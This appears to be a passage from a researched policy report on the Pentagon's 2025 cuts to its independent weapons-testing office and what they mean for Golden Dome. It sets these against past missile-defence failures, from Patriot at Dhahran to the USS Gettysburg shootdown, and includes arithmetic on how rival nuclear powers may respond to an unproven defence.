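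On 27 May, Hegseth signed the order to cut the office, and he announced it the next day. He reduced the staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive. He also ended all contractor support within about a week, which removed another 100 to 200 people, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Many of them came from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit research centre that had long supplied the office with technical experts. After 60 days, the director could ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense for more money.

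### Why did Hegseth cut it?

In his order, Hegseth gave efficiency as the reason. He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. In a video, he added that the services would be able to "go faster". Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, told CNN that the decision had "nothing to do with Golden Dome".

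Unnamed officials gave a different explanation. One defence official told Bertrand that the administration was worried about what independent oversight of Golden Dome might uncover, because it "only wants wins". Defense News's sources said Golden Dome was part of the reason for the cuts. They described long-standing tension between the office and the services, made worse by new pressure for quick successes, and called the April decision the final provocation. Later accounts sometimes overstate this claim. Breaking Defense's *Lawmakers press Pentagon on cuts to oversight of key missile defense programs* says Defense News reported that concerns about Golden Dome "primarily" drove the cuts, but Defense News had written "in part".

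Senator Mark Kelly asked Hegseth at a hearing whether Golden Dome was the reason. Hegseth answered that "the concerns were not specific to Golden Dome" and complained of years of problems, Defense Daily reports. This is a weaker denial than Parnell's, because the concerns could still include Golden Dome.

The timing fits the officials' account but does not prove it. The administration was cutting staff across the government that spring, and the services had complained about DOT&E for years. At least one of Bertrand's sources evidently worked for the office and had an interest in its survival. But two news organisations heard similar accounts from several people, and the Pentagon has not published the review that supposedly justified the cuts. It later confirmed to Senator Elizabeth Warren that DOGE had taken part, according to an August 2026 letter from her office (Office of Senator Elizabeth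 Warren, 2026). Golden Dome therefore seems likely to have contributed to the decision, though nobody outside the Pentagon can say how much.

The case for a smaller office was also reasonable. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary who had earlier run Pentagon acquisition, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the office had grown in scope over the years, that it was "burdensome", and that some reduction might make sense. He still thought it valuable and said that Congress trusts it as an honest broker. Zacharias agreed that the office did many things the law does not mention, such as looking for new test methods, but said that the services lack the staff to do them instead.

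The cuts to the office are expected to save less than 2% of the roughly $18.5 billion a year that Guetlein expects to spend on Golden Dome alone, one of the programmes the office checks. One official told Bertrand that the office never meant to slow the programme and that finding problems early is cheaper and faster. A single test that stopped the Pentagon from building a hundred faulty interceptors could easily save more than the cuts do.

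### What GAO found a year later

The Senate Armed Services Committee asked GAO to examine the cuts. GAO reported in June 2026 that the office had gone from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30. Of the 126 posts, 106 were filled when the cuts came, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*. Earlier news reports gave a starting figure of 94 people, probably because they counted staff differently.

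The office has since recovered some posts, though accounts of the cuts usually omit this. The totals below are sums of GAO's figures for authorised civilian posts in each area.

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
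| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The total for May 2025 is below 126, perhaps because the breakdown omits some kinds of post. The later figures are probably more useful for Golden Dome. Space and strategic warfare, which would presumably handle most of the programme's oversight, went from 14 posts to three and then back to nine. Cyber assessment has recovered almost completely. The office is larger than it was in June 2025 but still far smaller than before, and new employees cannot immediately replace people who spent ten years learning how missile defence tests go wrong.

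Before the cuts, the office followed about 250 programmes, or two to three per civilian post. Just after the cuts, it had more than eight per post. By January 2026 the number had fallen to a little under four, partly because the office had regained posts and partly because it had dropped programmes. These rough figures understate the change because they leave out the contractors, who did much of the technical work.

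The action officers, who each follow particular weapons, told the auditors that they had been given more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. Breaking Defense reports that electronic warfare was one of the fields where expertise was lacking. An attacker would probably try to jam Golden Dome's radars and data links, and an action officer without that expertise might approve a test plan that included no serious jamming.

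The way the Pentagon made the cuts caused other problems. IDA managed the office's store of test data, so when its contract stopped, the action officers lost access to the data for about two months. They also lost some of the secure rooms where they read classified material, which matters for a programme as secret as Golden Dome. Hegseth's order also abolished the posts of the civilian deputy directors, whose seniority had put the office "on more equal standing" with the generals and admirals who run weapons programmes, according to GAO's briefing, as quoted in Warren's letter.

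GAO credits the reorganisation with streamlining some processes. Its evidence of harm comes largely from interviews with the remaining staff, and it did not identify a faulty weapon that reached troops because of the cuts. Such a weapon would be hard to find so soon, since a fault that testers miss may not appear until years later, in combat. GAO therefore assessed what the office can do, and concluded that continued shortages would make effective oversight difficult.

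### The middle tier gap

GAO also looked at the middle tier of acquisition, the faster procurement route. Warren's letter quotes its finding that only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts were on the oversight list in February 2026. This was despite the $10.6 million Congress had provided in fiscal 2024 for more oversight of such programmes.

Low coverage can be reasonable, because some middle-tier efforts are small prototypes that may never reach troops, and it would be wasteful for DOT&E to follow all of them. But the action officers told GAO they were concerned that the services could use the route to avoid operational testing and live-fire testing, which measures the damage a weapon does or can survive. GAO did not report that any service had done this deliberately.

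Bertrand reports that Golden Dome will probably include more than 100 separate programmes. Some will be too cheap to reach the legal thresholds, and some may use the middle tier. Each service could then test its own part under its own rules, and nobody independent would test the whole chain from detection to intercept, which the first stage depends on.

### Which programmes left the list

Published counts of the programmes that the office dropped disagree.

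| Source | Before | After | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking Defense, October 2025, from lawmakers' letter | 251 | 157 | 94 |
| POGO | 251 | 152 | 99 |
| GAO's yearly figures, fiscal 2024 and 2025 | 265 | 173 | 92 |
| Breaking Defense, June 2026 | 173 | 83 | 90 |

The Project On Government Oversight (POGO) is a watchdog group in Washington. Some of the figures in the table come from subtraction. GAO's yearly figures are the best guide because GAO obtained them from the office itself. Based on those figures, the last row is almost certainly a misreading, because it treats 173 as the number of programmes before the removals when it was the number after them. The other differences are small and may come from counting on different dates. The list shrank by more than a third on any of the plausible figures.

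The removals came to light in August 2025. On 5 August, Carroll Quade, whom Hegseth had put in charge of the office, sent Warren a list of 251 programmes. Two days later, the office published a much shorter list dated 31 July, five days before his letter. Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, wrote to Hegseth in October that this raised the possibility that the Pentagon had deliberately misled Congress. Quade may instead have sent an outdated list by mistake. According to Breaking Defense, employees told GAO that the office had removed some programmes because they had been cancelled or merged, and others because it decided they no longer needed oversight.

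Several of the removed programmes could matter a great deal to Golden Dome. The October letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) lists the Upgraded Early Warning Radar, two infrared satellite programmes for missile warning, and the second batch of the Proliferated Warfighter Space Architecture, the Space Development Agency's large network of small satellites that track missiles and carry data. Interceptors cannot compensate if these sensors fail to detect or track a missile.

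GAO reported in January 2026 that the Space Development Agency had overstated the readiness of its missile-tracking satellites. GAO can therefore catch some problems that DOT&E might miss, but it mostly reviews costs, schedules and the maturity of technology. It does not approve test plans and would not normally ask for tests with a more realistic decoy or a jammed data link.

### Is Golden Dome on the list now?

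The public record does not show whether DOT&E oversees Golden Dome today. The April 2025 memo either added Golden Dome to the oversight list or announced that the office would add it. In his August reply to Warren, Quade wrote that the office would work with others "to determine the appropriate level of oversight", which suggests that it had not yet decided, or had reopened the decision. The memo also predates the cuts and the shorter list, so it is not proof of current oversight.

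The office still reports on the Missile Defense Agency's existing network, which has its own chapter in the fiscal 2025 report. This gives it a view of many of the weapons in the first stage. But assessing every interceptor in that network would not cover the new software that will choose between them.

The Pentagon could say whether Golden Dome is on DOT&E's oversight list as a single programme, and whether DOT&E must approve an operational test plan before 2028, without revealing where any radar is or how many missiles it can track. In August 2026, Warren and Norcross asked what risks the Pentagon was accepting by reducing oversight in several areas, including missile defence, and whether DOT&E still had the experts it needed.

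### The missing reports

On 27 July 2026, DOT&E's website still listed its annual reports from 2000 to 2025. On 30 July the office's new director, Amy Henninger, restricted access to these reports, none of which was classified. Readers now need a Common Access Card, an identity card that the Pentagon issues after a background check, according to *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times.

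The Pentagon said that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts from the reports into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles". The risk is real in principle, because a reader could follow the same missile defence problem through 25 reports and learn which weaknesses the Pentagon was slow to correct. Software makes this much quicker. But the reports had been public for years, so foreign intelligence services presumably have copies, and removing them now mainly affects new readers. The Pentagon's argument would be stronger for reports not yet published.

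POGO found that the files were still on the Pentagon's website on 17 August, although the links to them had been removed, and it posted copies on its own site. It also found that the oversight lists had become harder to reach, which makes it even harder to check whether Golden Dome is on them.

The law appears to support the critics. One law requires the office to give Congress an unclassified annual report that needs no distribution controls, and another requires the Pentagon to publish such reports online. The Pentagon briefly removed the reports once before, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but still gave printed copies to news organisations. This time it replied that access is "not restricted for defence partners", which does not answer the complaint that the public has lost access.

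Congress will still receive the reports. But in LaPlante's account, the office's influence also depends on the press, because a service finds it harder to ignore a fault that newspapers have described. In Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), Gabe Murphy, an analyst at Taxpayers for Common Sense, which opposes Golden Dome, says officials know the space-based interceptors will perform badly in real tests. He may be right about the interceptors, but the secrecy is not evidence of what officials know, because a Pentagon confident in its weapons might also want to hide their remaining weaknesses.

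### Who is left to check

The Missile Defense Agency leads the testing of Golden Dome and is also helping to build it. The services have their own test organisations, which are separate from their programme offices but report to the same military leaders. A Defense News source doubted that a service test office could organise a realistic trial of Golden Dome, with hundreds of warheads, "all kinds of countermeasures" and cyber attacks at once.

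DOT&E says it can still do its job. In the introduction to the fiscal 2025 report, published in March 2026, Quade wrote that the office had kept its "objectivity and independence". He wants it to use data from every stage of a weapon's life, including contractors' own tests, and to remove the barriers between developmental and operational testing. This follows much of GAO's earlier advice about involving testers sooner.

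This approach requires more skill from the office, because contractors choose the conditions of their own tests and the office has to work out which results would hold in an attack and which depend on an easy target. Quade himself wrote that testers of complex weapons need "deep and broad cutting-edge expertise". Three months later, GAO reported that the office's staff were overseeing programmes in fields they did not know. By then the office was studying its workload at Congress's request, but it had not yet said how many people it needed.

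## What happened when earlier missile defences were fielded before testing was complete?

The United States fielded a homeland missile defence by a date a president chose and did much of the testing afterwards. On 17 December 2002, President George W. Bush announced that interceptors against long-range missiles would go into service in 2004. Six days earlier, the latest intercept test had failed because a pin broke and the kill vehicle never separated from its rocket.

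### Ground-based Midcourse Defense and the 2004 date

In January 2002, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld freed the Missile Defense Agency from the Pentagon's usual rules for setting requirements and buying weapons. The agency could therefore put interceptors in silos before completing operational testing, while the programme was formally still in development. The exemption also made the programme harder to audit. GAO found that the agency had charged 32 Aegis interceptors to its 2004 block of work, although only 11 were due in 2004 and 2005.

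By the time of Bush's announcement, the agency had run eight intercept tests of Ground-based Midcourse Defense and hit the target in five. All eight used a substitute for the rocket that later went into the silos, and in several the mock warhead transmitted its own position. Using a transmitter in place of a radar that did not yet exist is reasonable in a developmental test, but a real warhead would not transmit its position to the defence.

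The first interceptor went into its silo at Fort Greely, Alaska, in July 2004. The agency then tried to test the new interceptor against a target in December 2004 and February 2005, but both times it failed to leave the ground. A software problem stopped the first launch, and the second failed because the arms that hold the interceptor in its silo did not fully retract. The new interceptor did not hit a target until September 2006, after the homeland defence had relied on it for two years.

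GAO reported in *Defense Acquisitions* in 2006 that time pressure had led the Missile Defense Agency to develop the technology, finish the design, and build and field the interceptors all at once, before any end-to-end test. It found the performance of some interceptors questionable. The agency had been more careful with two weapons it was not fielding, the Airborne Laser and the Kinetic Energy Interceptor, and had set out to prove their technology first. When the Pentagon later cancelled both, it had no fielded units to repair.

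### The faults in the silos

Up to December 2023, Ground-based Midcourse Defense hit its target in 12 of 21 intercept tests, or 57%.

| Period | Tests | Hits |
|---|---|---|
| October 1999 to December 2002 | 8 | 5 |
| December 2004 to December 2008 | 6 | 3 |
| January 2010 to July 2013 | 3 | 0 |
| June 2014 to December 2023 | 4 | 4 |

The total depends slightly on what counts as a test, because one of the failures, in 2007, occurred when the target flew off course. The four recent successes are encouraging, but both the equipment and the targets changed from test to test. Even if all four had tested the same system under the same conditions, the 95% lower bound on the success rate would be only 47%.

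The agency was also slow to make the tests realistic. It did not test the system against an ICBM-range target until May 2017, almost 13 years after the first interceptor went into its silo. An ordinary Army crew operated the system in that test and knew that a launch was coming, but not exactly when. The agency did not fire two interceptors at one target until 2019, although commanders had long planned to fire several at each warhead.

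The most expensive mistake involved a newer kill vehicle, the CE-II, which failed its first two intercept tests, in January and December 2010. The agency kept building it during testing and delivered 12 interceptors before stopping in 2011. Engineers traced the second failure to vibration that upset the guidance unit, and the CE-II did not hit a target until June 2014. The cost of proving in flight tests that it worked rose from $236 million to about $1 billion, according to GAO findings reproduced by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The agency also had to plan repairs to 10 interceptors already built.

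The older kill vehicle, which equipped about two-thirds of the interceptors then in service, had its own failure in July 2013. *More Problems with U.S. Missile Defense Interceptors* (Grego, 2015) described two more flaws that GAO had reported in the kill vehicles. In January 2016 the agency flew an interceptor past a target to test new thrusters, and the military announced the flight as a success. Pentagon scientists later told the Los Angeles Times that one thruster had stopped working and that the kill vehicle had passed the target at 20 times the planned distance.

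Officials disagreed about what the tests proved. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, DOT&E judged in its fiscal 2015 report that the system could defend the country against a limited attack from North Korea or Iran. GAO said in February 2016 that the flight tests were "insufficient to demonstrate that an operationally useful defense capability exists". The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because DOT&E could also draw on simulations and ground tests. But GAO had the better case, because the system had by then been in service for more than 11 years without a test against an ICBM-range target.

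The Pentagon tried to replace the troubled kill vehicles with a new design. Its estimated cost rose by more than 230% between 2015 and 2019, according to Defense News' *Canceled missile defense warheads cost tripled, schedule slipped despite numerous warnings* (2020), and the Pentagon then cancelled it over design problems. The Pentagon next began work on a whole new interceptor. Defense News' *Next-gen homeland defense interceptor plans are risky, watchdog says* (2024) reports that GAO found the programme again planned to overlap design and production, this time to speed up flight tests, while Congress pressed for delivery before the Missile Defense Agency's own target of 2028.

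The schedule determined how many faulty interceptors the agency had built by the time it found the faults, but not every fault can be blamed on the 2004 date. GAO lists that date among several "challenging priorities", along with the Secretary of Defense's 2013 promise to add 14 interceptors by the end of 2017, and some parts would have failed on any schedule.

Supporters of the early deployment could argue that an unreliable defence was better than none, because North Korea had fired a rocket over Japan in 1998 and nobody knew in 2002 how soon it would have an ICBM. North Korea did not test one until July 2017, so the agency could have spent several more years testing before it filled the silos, with very little loss of protection for the United States. Bush could not have known this, but the episode is a reason to ask how soon a threat will arrive before accepting a deadline based on it.

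### Patriot at Dhahran, 1991

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot battery was protecting the area but did not fire. GAO traced the failure to the way the battery's computer kept time.

The computer counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 1/10 to get seconds. In binary, 1/10 is an endless fraction, as 1/3 is in decimal, so the computer had to cut it off after 24 binary digits. This made each tenth of a second too short by about 0.000000095 seconds. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths of a second, so the total error was

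3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

After first detecting an object, the radar predicts where the object will be next and searches only a small region around that point. GAO calculated that a timing error of 0.34 seconds shifted this region by 687 metres. The radar therefore found nothing there and treated the first detection as a false alarm.

Tracking depends on the difference between two times, so a clock error would have done little harm if it had been the same throughout the software. But as the mathematician Robert Skeel explained in 1992, programmers had improved the time conversion in only some parts of the software. This partial improvement made the system worse because the errors no longer cancelled out.

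The Army had designed Patriot to move around Europe and shoot down Soviet aircraft, running for a few hours at a time, and no test had covered days of continuous operation. On 11 February, Israeli crews told the Army that accuracy fell after only eight hours of continuous operation. Programmers released corrected software on 16 February. The Army then warned crews against "very long run times" but did not say how long was too long. Restarting the computer would have cleared the error in about a minute. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

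The Gulf War also showed how hard it is to measure success in combat. President George H. W. Bush said at the time that Patriots had intercepted 41 of 42 Scuds. GAO later found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9% of engagements. The true success rate may have been higher, but the Army had collected too little data to tell.

### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

By the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Army had greatly improved Patriot's performance against missiles. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and destroyed eight for certain and probably the ninth. But Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three people on board.

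The Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. A British board of inquiry found that the software's rule for recognising such missiles was too broad, because it covered types from around the world rather than those Iraq might have. The aircraft's friend-or-foe transponder, which answers a radio challenge from friendly forces, was probably not working. The Patriot crew had trained to recognise threats but had much less practice at recognising false alarms. In the F/A-18's case, the software reported a ballistic missile.

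According to the task force, Patriot's operation was largely automatic and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That made sense for the heavy missile attacks that Patriot's designers expected. In Iraq, however, there were only a few missiles among some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. If the software had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms, against nine real missiles. Operators would then have had good reason to doubt an alarm, even though the software had classified 99.99% of flights correctly.

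Exercises had already shown that Patriot's friend-or-foe equipment performed poorly, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had corrected it. It also criticised the weak links between Patriot and other sensors, which left crews with little else to check the software against. It recommended giving operators more control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the shootdowns, later argued that supervising an automatic weapon takes more expertise than operating a manual one.

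### The Gettysburg, 2024

Better links between sensors can also mislead a crew when they fail. Early on 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy jets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile hit an F/A-18 after its two crew members had ejected, and both survived. The other passed one or two plane lengths behind a second jet. The Gettysburg's crew had mistaken the aircraft for anti-ship cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen. The mistake came during a real attack, in which the ships had shot down two cruise missiles and two drones, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

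Several safeguards had stopped working. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been out for about three hours that evening. The cruiser's friend-or-foe system had been failing on and off for weeks, but the sailors on duty did not know it was down. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the Gettysburg had also limited its main radar's coverage while a helicopter landed, and that the radar aircraft overhead was having problems too. The investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and the friend-or-foe system were working.

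People were in control throughout, but this did not prevent the mistake. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), a voice on the radio called "Stop shooting at us", but the battle watch captain did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. The investigators judged that the commanding officer was wrong to shoot, given the information available to him, and the Navy relieved him of command in January 2025.

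The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), blames too little joint training, weak backup on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion in the strike group. These were real problems. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group, and one official complained that a two-day joint exercise left no time to try something else when a procedure did not work. But the summary omits the software, even though a Navy officer told reporters that the friend-or-foe fault affected ships "across the board", and the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies.

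Aegis first went to sea in 1983, so it was a mature system rather than one rushed into service. More than 30 American warships had taken part in sustained combat in the region, and the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023. But the Navy learned how widespread the friend-or-foe fault was only after a cruiser had shot down a Navy jet. Heavy use exposes faults, but the Navy also needs people assigned to look for them and sailors who report broken equipment.

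### Friendly fire in the war with Iran

Official accounts confirm one serious friendly-fire incident in the 2026 war with Iran. On 2 March local time, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members survived. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, still lists the three jets as lost to friendly fire.

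The "air defences" may have been an aircraft rather than ground-based missiles. People familiar with the matter told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was responsible. If they are right, the incident provides little evidence about automated missile batteries, though it still shows how easily allies under attack can fail to identify each other.

The facts are less certain in Bahrain, where an explosion on 9 March damaged homes and injured 32 people. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said an Iranian drone had hit the neighbourhood and denied a Patriot had gone astray. Bahrain later acknowledged that a Patriot was involved, The Jerusalem Post reported. But its government maintains that the missile stopped a drone that would have killed many people, according to Mills (2026), in *Bahrain cites Patriot interception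 March 9 Iranian drone incident*.

In *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, Lewis, Duitsman and Lair dispute the first official account. They judge with moderate to high confidence that an American-operated Patriot interceptor flew over the area, and they blame it for most of the damage, partly because they found no drone debris. Their analysis is a strong reason to doubt that account, but no government has confirmed a failed interception.

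### Iron Dome, 2011

Israel built Iron Dome quickly, and it has worked well. The government approved full development in 2007, the first battery went into service in March 2011, and it made its first interception 11 days later. Israel's State Comptroller criticised Brigadier General Daniel Gold, the official in charge of military research, for starting work on the programme before he had the authority.

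Iron Dome and Ground-based Midcourse Defense both skipped approvals, so the difference between them had other causes. Iron Dome's task was easier, because the early rockets from Gaza were short-range, followed predictable arcs and carried no decoys. The rockets also came in large numbers, and developers could study each round of fighting and change the software before the next. Most carried small warheads, and people in the target area had sirens and shelters, so a miss was dangerous but rarely caused mass casualties.

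Iron Dome's mistaken launches were cheap. In March 2018, the system misidentified machine-gun fire from Gaza as rockets and fired about 20 interceptors at it. The interceptors cost roughly $50,000 each, so the mistake cost about a million dollars, and the military could adjust the system's sensitivity afterwards.

How well Iron Dome worked in its early years is disputed. Israel's military said the system stopped about 85% of the rockets it engaged in 2012 and about 90% in 2014. Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, put the 2012 figure below 10%. He argued that an interceptor has to meet a rocket nearly head-on to set off the rocket's warhead, and that videos showed many interceptors approaching from the side or from behind. His critics answered that he had seen only a fraction of the interceptions and did not know the rockets' paths.

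Michael Armstrong, an operations researcher at Brock University, used rocket counts, casualties and property damage instead of videos. He estimated that Iron Dome probably stopped less than a third of the threatening rockets in 2012 but between 59% and 75% in 2014. If he is right, the official figures were too high, but the system still improved a great deal in two years. He could make these estimates because Iron Dome had been used so much in combat, and nobody could do the same for a defence that had never faced an attack.

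### Ukraine's air defences

Ukraine has had to adapt its air defences during the war. Its forces began with Soviet launchers and later fitted some of them with Western missiles. To track drones, they set up thousands of cheap microphones that detect engine noise and send the drone's position to teams with machine guns. They could test an idea during the next raid, often within days, and drop it if it failed.

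Interception rates depended heavily on the target. General Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, reported in August 2024 that Ukraine had shot down about two-thirds of Russian attack drones but fewer than 5% of Iskander-M and similar ballistic missiles. The ballistic figure does not measure Patriot's performance, because Ukraine had only a few Patriot batteries and many missiles fell in areas they did not cover. A government at war also has reasons to exaggerate its successes, and outsiders often cannot find the wreckage needed to check its claims.

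Ukraine's interception rate for ballistic missiles fell from 37% in August 2025 to 6% in September, according to a Financial Times analysis of Ukrainian air force figures. Officials and analysts thought Russia had changed its missiles so that they manoeuvred or dived steeply just before impact. Monthly figures are noisy, and a shortage of interceptors may have contributed. But if Russia did change its missiles, two years of Patriot successes in Ukraine were much weaker evidence of how well the defences would keep working than they had seemed. Ukraine could at least see the decline and look for a remedy before the next attack.

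### Which of these advantages would a nuclear shield have?

Iron Dome and Ukraine's drone defences had frequent real attacks to learn from, fairly simple targets, small losses from each failure and quick feedback. Patriot in 1991 had some of these advantages and still failed at Dhahran because the correction arrived a day late. The success of early fielding depends on whether developers can find and correct a fault before it does unacceptable harm.

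Ground-based Midcourse Defense has not fired at an enemy missile in more than 20 years, and it had only four intercept tests between June 2014 and December 2023. At that pace, an engineer who spent a whole career on the system would see perhaps 15 tests.

A single failure would also do far more harm in a homeland defence against nuclear weapons. If Iron Dome misses one rocket in ten, Israel suffers some damage and the developers get more data, but a country that misses one nuclear warhead in ten could lose a city. Engaging the wrong target could be just as serious if it belonged to another nuclear power.

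Only a small attacker, such as North Korea, might present simple targets. Russia and China could study Golden Dome for years before an attack, while the system's engineers could not see how new Russian and Chinese missiles performed against it.

Some parts of Golden Dome would give developers better opportunities to learn. Its satellites can track foreign missile tests and space launches, so developers can compare predicted paths with real ones many times a year. Developers of batteries that defend against drones and cruise missiles can draw on experience from the Middle East and Ukraine. Fielding these parts early and improving them in use may well be sensible. The case for early fielding is weakest for interceptors that must pick out nuclear warheads in space, and for software that would fire those interceptors automatically.

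### What carries over to learned software

Most of the software in these cases followed written rules, so the failures were not failures of machine learning. Many did not involve a software decision. AI would not have fixed the broken pin in 2002 or made the silo arms retract in 2005. A better classifier might have told the Tornado from an anti-radiation missile, so anyone who opposed AI because of the Patriot shootdowns would have to explain why the old rule was safer.

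The faults outside the software apply more directly to AI-enabled defences. A learned model would also depend on friend-or-foe signals that can fail, networks that can drop out, and crews who may not know that either has happened. If it had been trained on data in which the transponders always worked, it might give a wrong answer with high confidence when one failed. Crews are also likely to trust the automation, as the Patriot crews did.

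Learned software would be harder to repair after a failure. Once investigators understood the clock error at Dhahran, they could calculate how far off the radar would look after any number of hours. After the Tornado's loss, they could find the rule that was too broad and tighten it. Engineers could retrain a model on the Tornado's track, but the retrained model might be worse at recognising real missiles.

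## How do rival nuclear powers respond to a defence whose performance nobody knows?

Russian and Chinese planners know less about how Golden Dome will perform than its own engineers do, but they can't wait for test results. A missile force takes years to build and stays in service for decades, so they have to guess now what defences it will face. Lamb and Grego (2026), two physicists who oppose the programme, argue in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* that rivals react both to what they think a defence can do today and to what they fear it could do later. If so, even a defence that works badly can make rivals enlarge their arsenals.

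### Two kinds of stability

Strategic stability consists of crisis stability, in which neither side expects to do better by firing first in a crisis, and arms-race stability, in which neither expects to gain by enlarging its arsenal. Two countries can have one without the other. For example, if both hide their missiles in submarines, neither has much reason to fire first, but they may still compete to build more submarines.

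Both kinds of stability depend on second-strike capability. A country that is sure it can retaliate after any attack can wait in a crisis and has less need for extra weapons. A rival's missile defence can weaken that assurance even if it could never stop a full attack, because the rival could strike first, destroy most of the country's missiles on the ground, and use the defence against the few that survived. *Missile Defense Reimagined* (Deaile, 2026) examines Golden Dome using the ideas of the American Cold War strategists Bernard Brodie, Thomas Schelling and Herman Kahn.

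### An invented example

Suppose a state has 300 nuclear warheads, and its adversary could destroy 90% of them in a first strike. Suppose the adversary also has a defence that can engage up to 100 warheads and stops 80% of those it engages.

If the state fires everything first, the defence stops 80 warheads and 220 arrive. If the state waits and the adversary strikes, only 30 of its warheads survive. The defence engages all 30, and 6 arrive. The table gives averages. Suppose also that the state's leaders think they need 30 warheads to arrive in retaliation to deter an attack.

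| | Arrive if the state fires first | Arrive if it retaliates | Arsenal needed for 30 to arrive in retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 300 | 30 | 300 |
| Defence stops 40% of the warheads it engages | 260 | 18 | 500 |
| Defence stops 80% of the warheads it engages | 220 | 6 | 1,100 |

With 1,100 warheads, 110 survive the first strike. The defence engages 100 of them and stops 80, so 30 arrive. If the defence stops only 40% of the warheads it engages, the state needs 50 survivors for 30 to arrive, because the defence stops 20.

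The defence makes a crisis more dangerous because the adversary might be willing to risk 6 warheads but not 30. The state's leaders know this, so if they believe an attack is coming, they have a strong reason to fire before they lose their missiles.

The arms race depends on what the rival's planners believe. Suppose the defence really stops 40% of warheads, but its owner claims 80% and nobody outside can check. A cautious planner will build 1,100 warheads when 500 would be enough, adding 600 solely because of the claim. The build-up also leaves the defender worse off. Without a defence, the rival could have hit it with 300 warheads. After the build-up, an all-out attack would deliver 1,020 even if the defence performed as claimed. According to Brookings' *The right dome for America* (2026), Golden Dome risks an arms race without the promised protection.

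The state has alternatives to building more warheads. If it hid its missiles well enough for 37% to survive instead of 10%, about 30 of its original 300 warheads would get through in retaliation. If only 30 warheads survived but each flew with nine decoys that the defence could not distinguish from it, the defence would fire its 100 shots at 300 objects and about 22 warheads would arrive. The state could instead plan to launch as soon as it detected an attack, which needs few new weapons but makes a false alarm far more dangerous.

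The effect of such a defence depends on the size of the rival's arsenal. Russia has about 1,700 warheads deployed on long-range weapons, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). On the example's assumptions, 170 would survive a first strike and 90 of those would get through the defence. China has a little over 600 warheads in total, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026), and about 12 would get through. Both countries have mobile missiles and submarines, so a real first strike would probably destroy much less than 90% of their warheads. But a defence of this size should still worry China more than Russia.

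### What Moscow and Beijing say

Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin called Golden Dome "deeply destabilizing" in May 2025, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement by the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2025). They accused unnamed nuclear powers of preparing to strike first with precise conventional weapons, perhaps combined with nuclear ones, and then use missile defences "to repel a radically weakened retaliatory strike". They also objected to American plans to destroy missiles before launch, a capability Trump's executive order had requested. Such weapons would add to the danger by leaving fewer missiles to retaliate.

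This complaint was much more detailed than before. In 2019 the two countries had said only that American missile defence plans would have an "extremely negative effect" on stability (Liang, 2025, *China, Russia Sharpen 'Golden Dome' Missile Defense Critique*). Xi and Putin repeated the new complaint in May 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Russia and China scold the United States over 'Golden Dome' plans*.

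They also argue that limits on offensive weapons are inseparable from limits on defences. The United States has accepted this link. Dmitry Medvedev, the former Russian president, noted in January 2026 that the preamble of New START, the last US-Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, recognised it, according to Fox News' *Russia reportedly slams Trump's Golden Dome as 'provocative'*. The Pentagon still acknowledged the link in its 2022 missile defence review.

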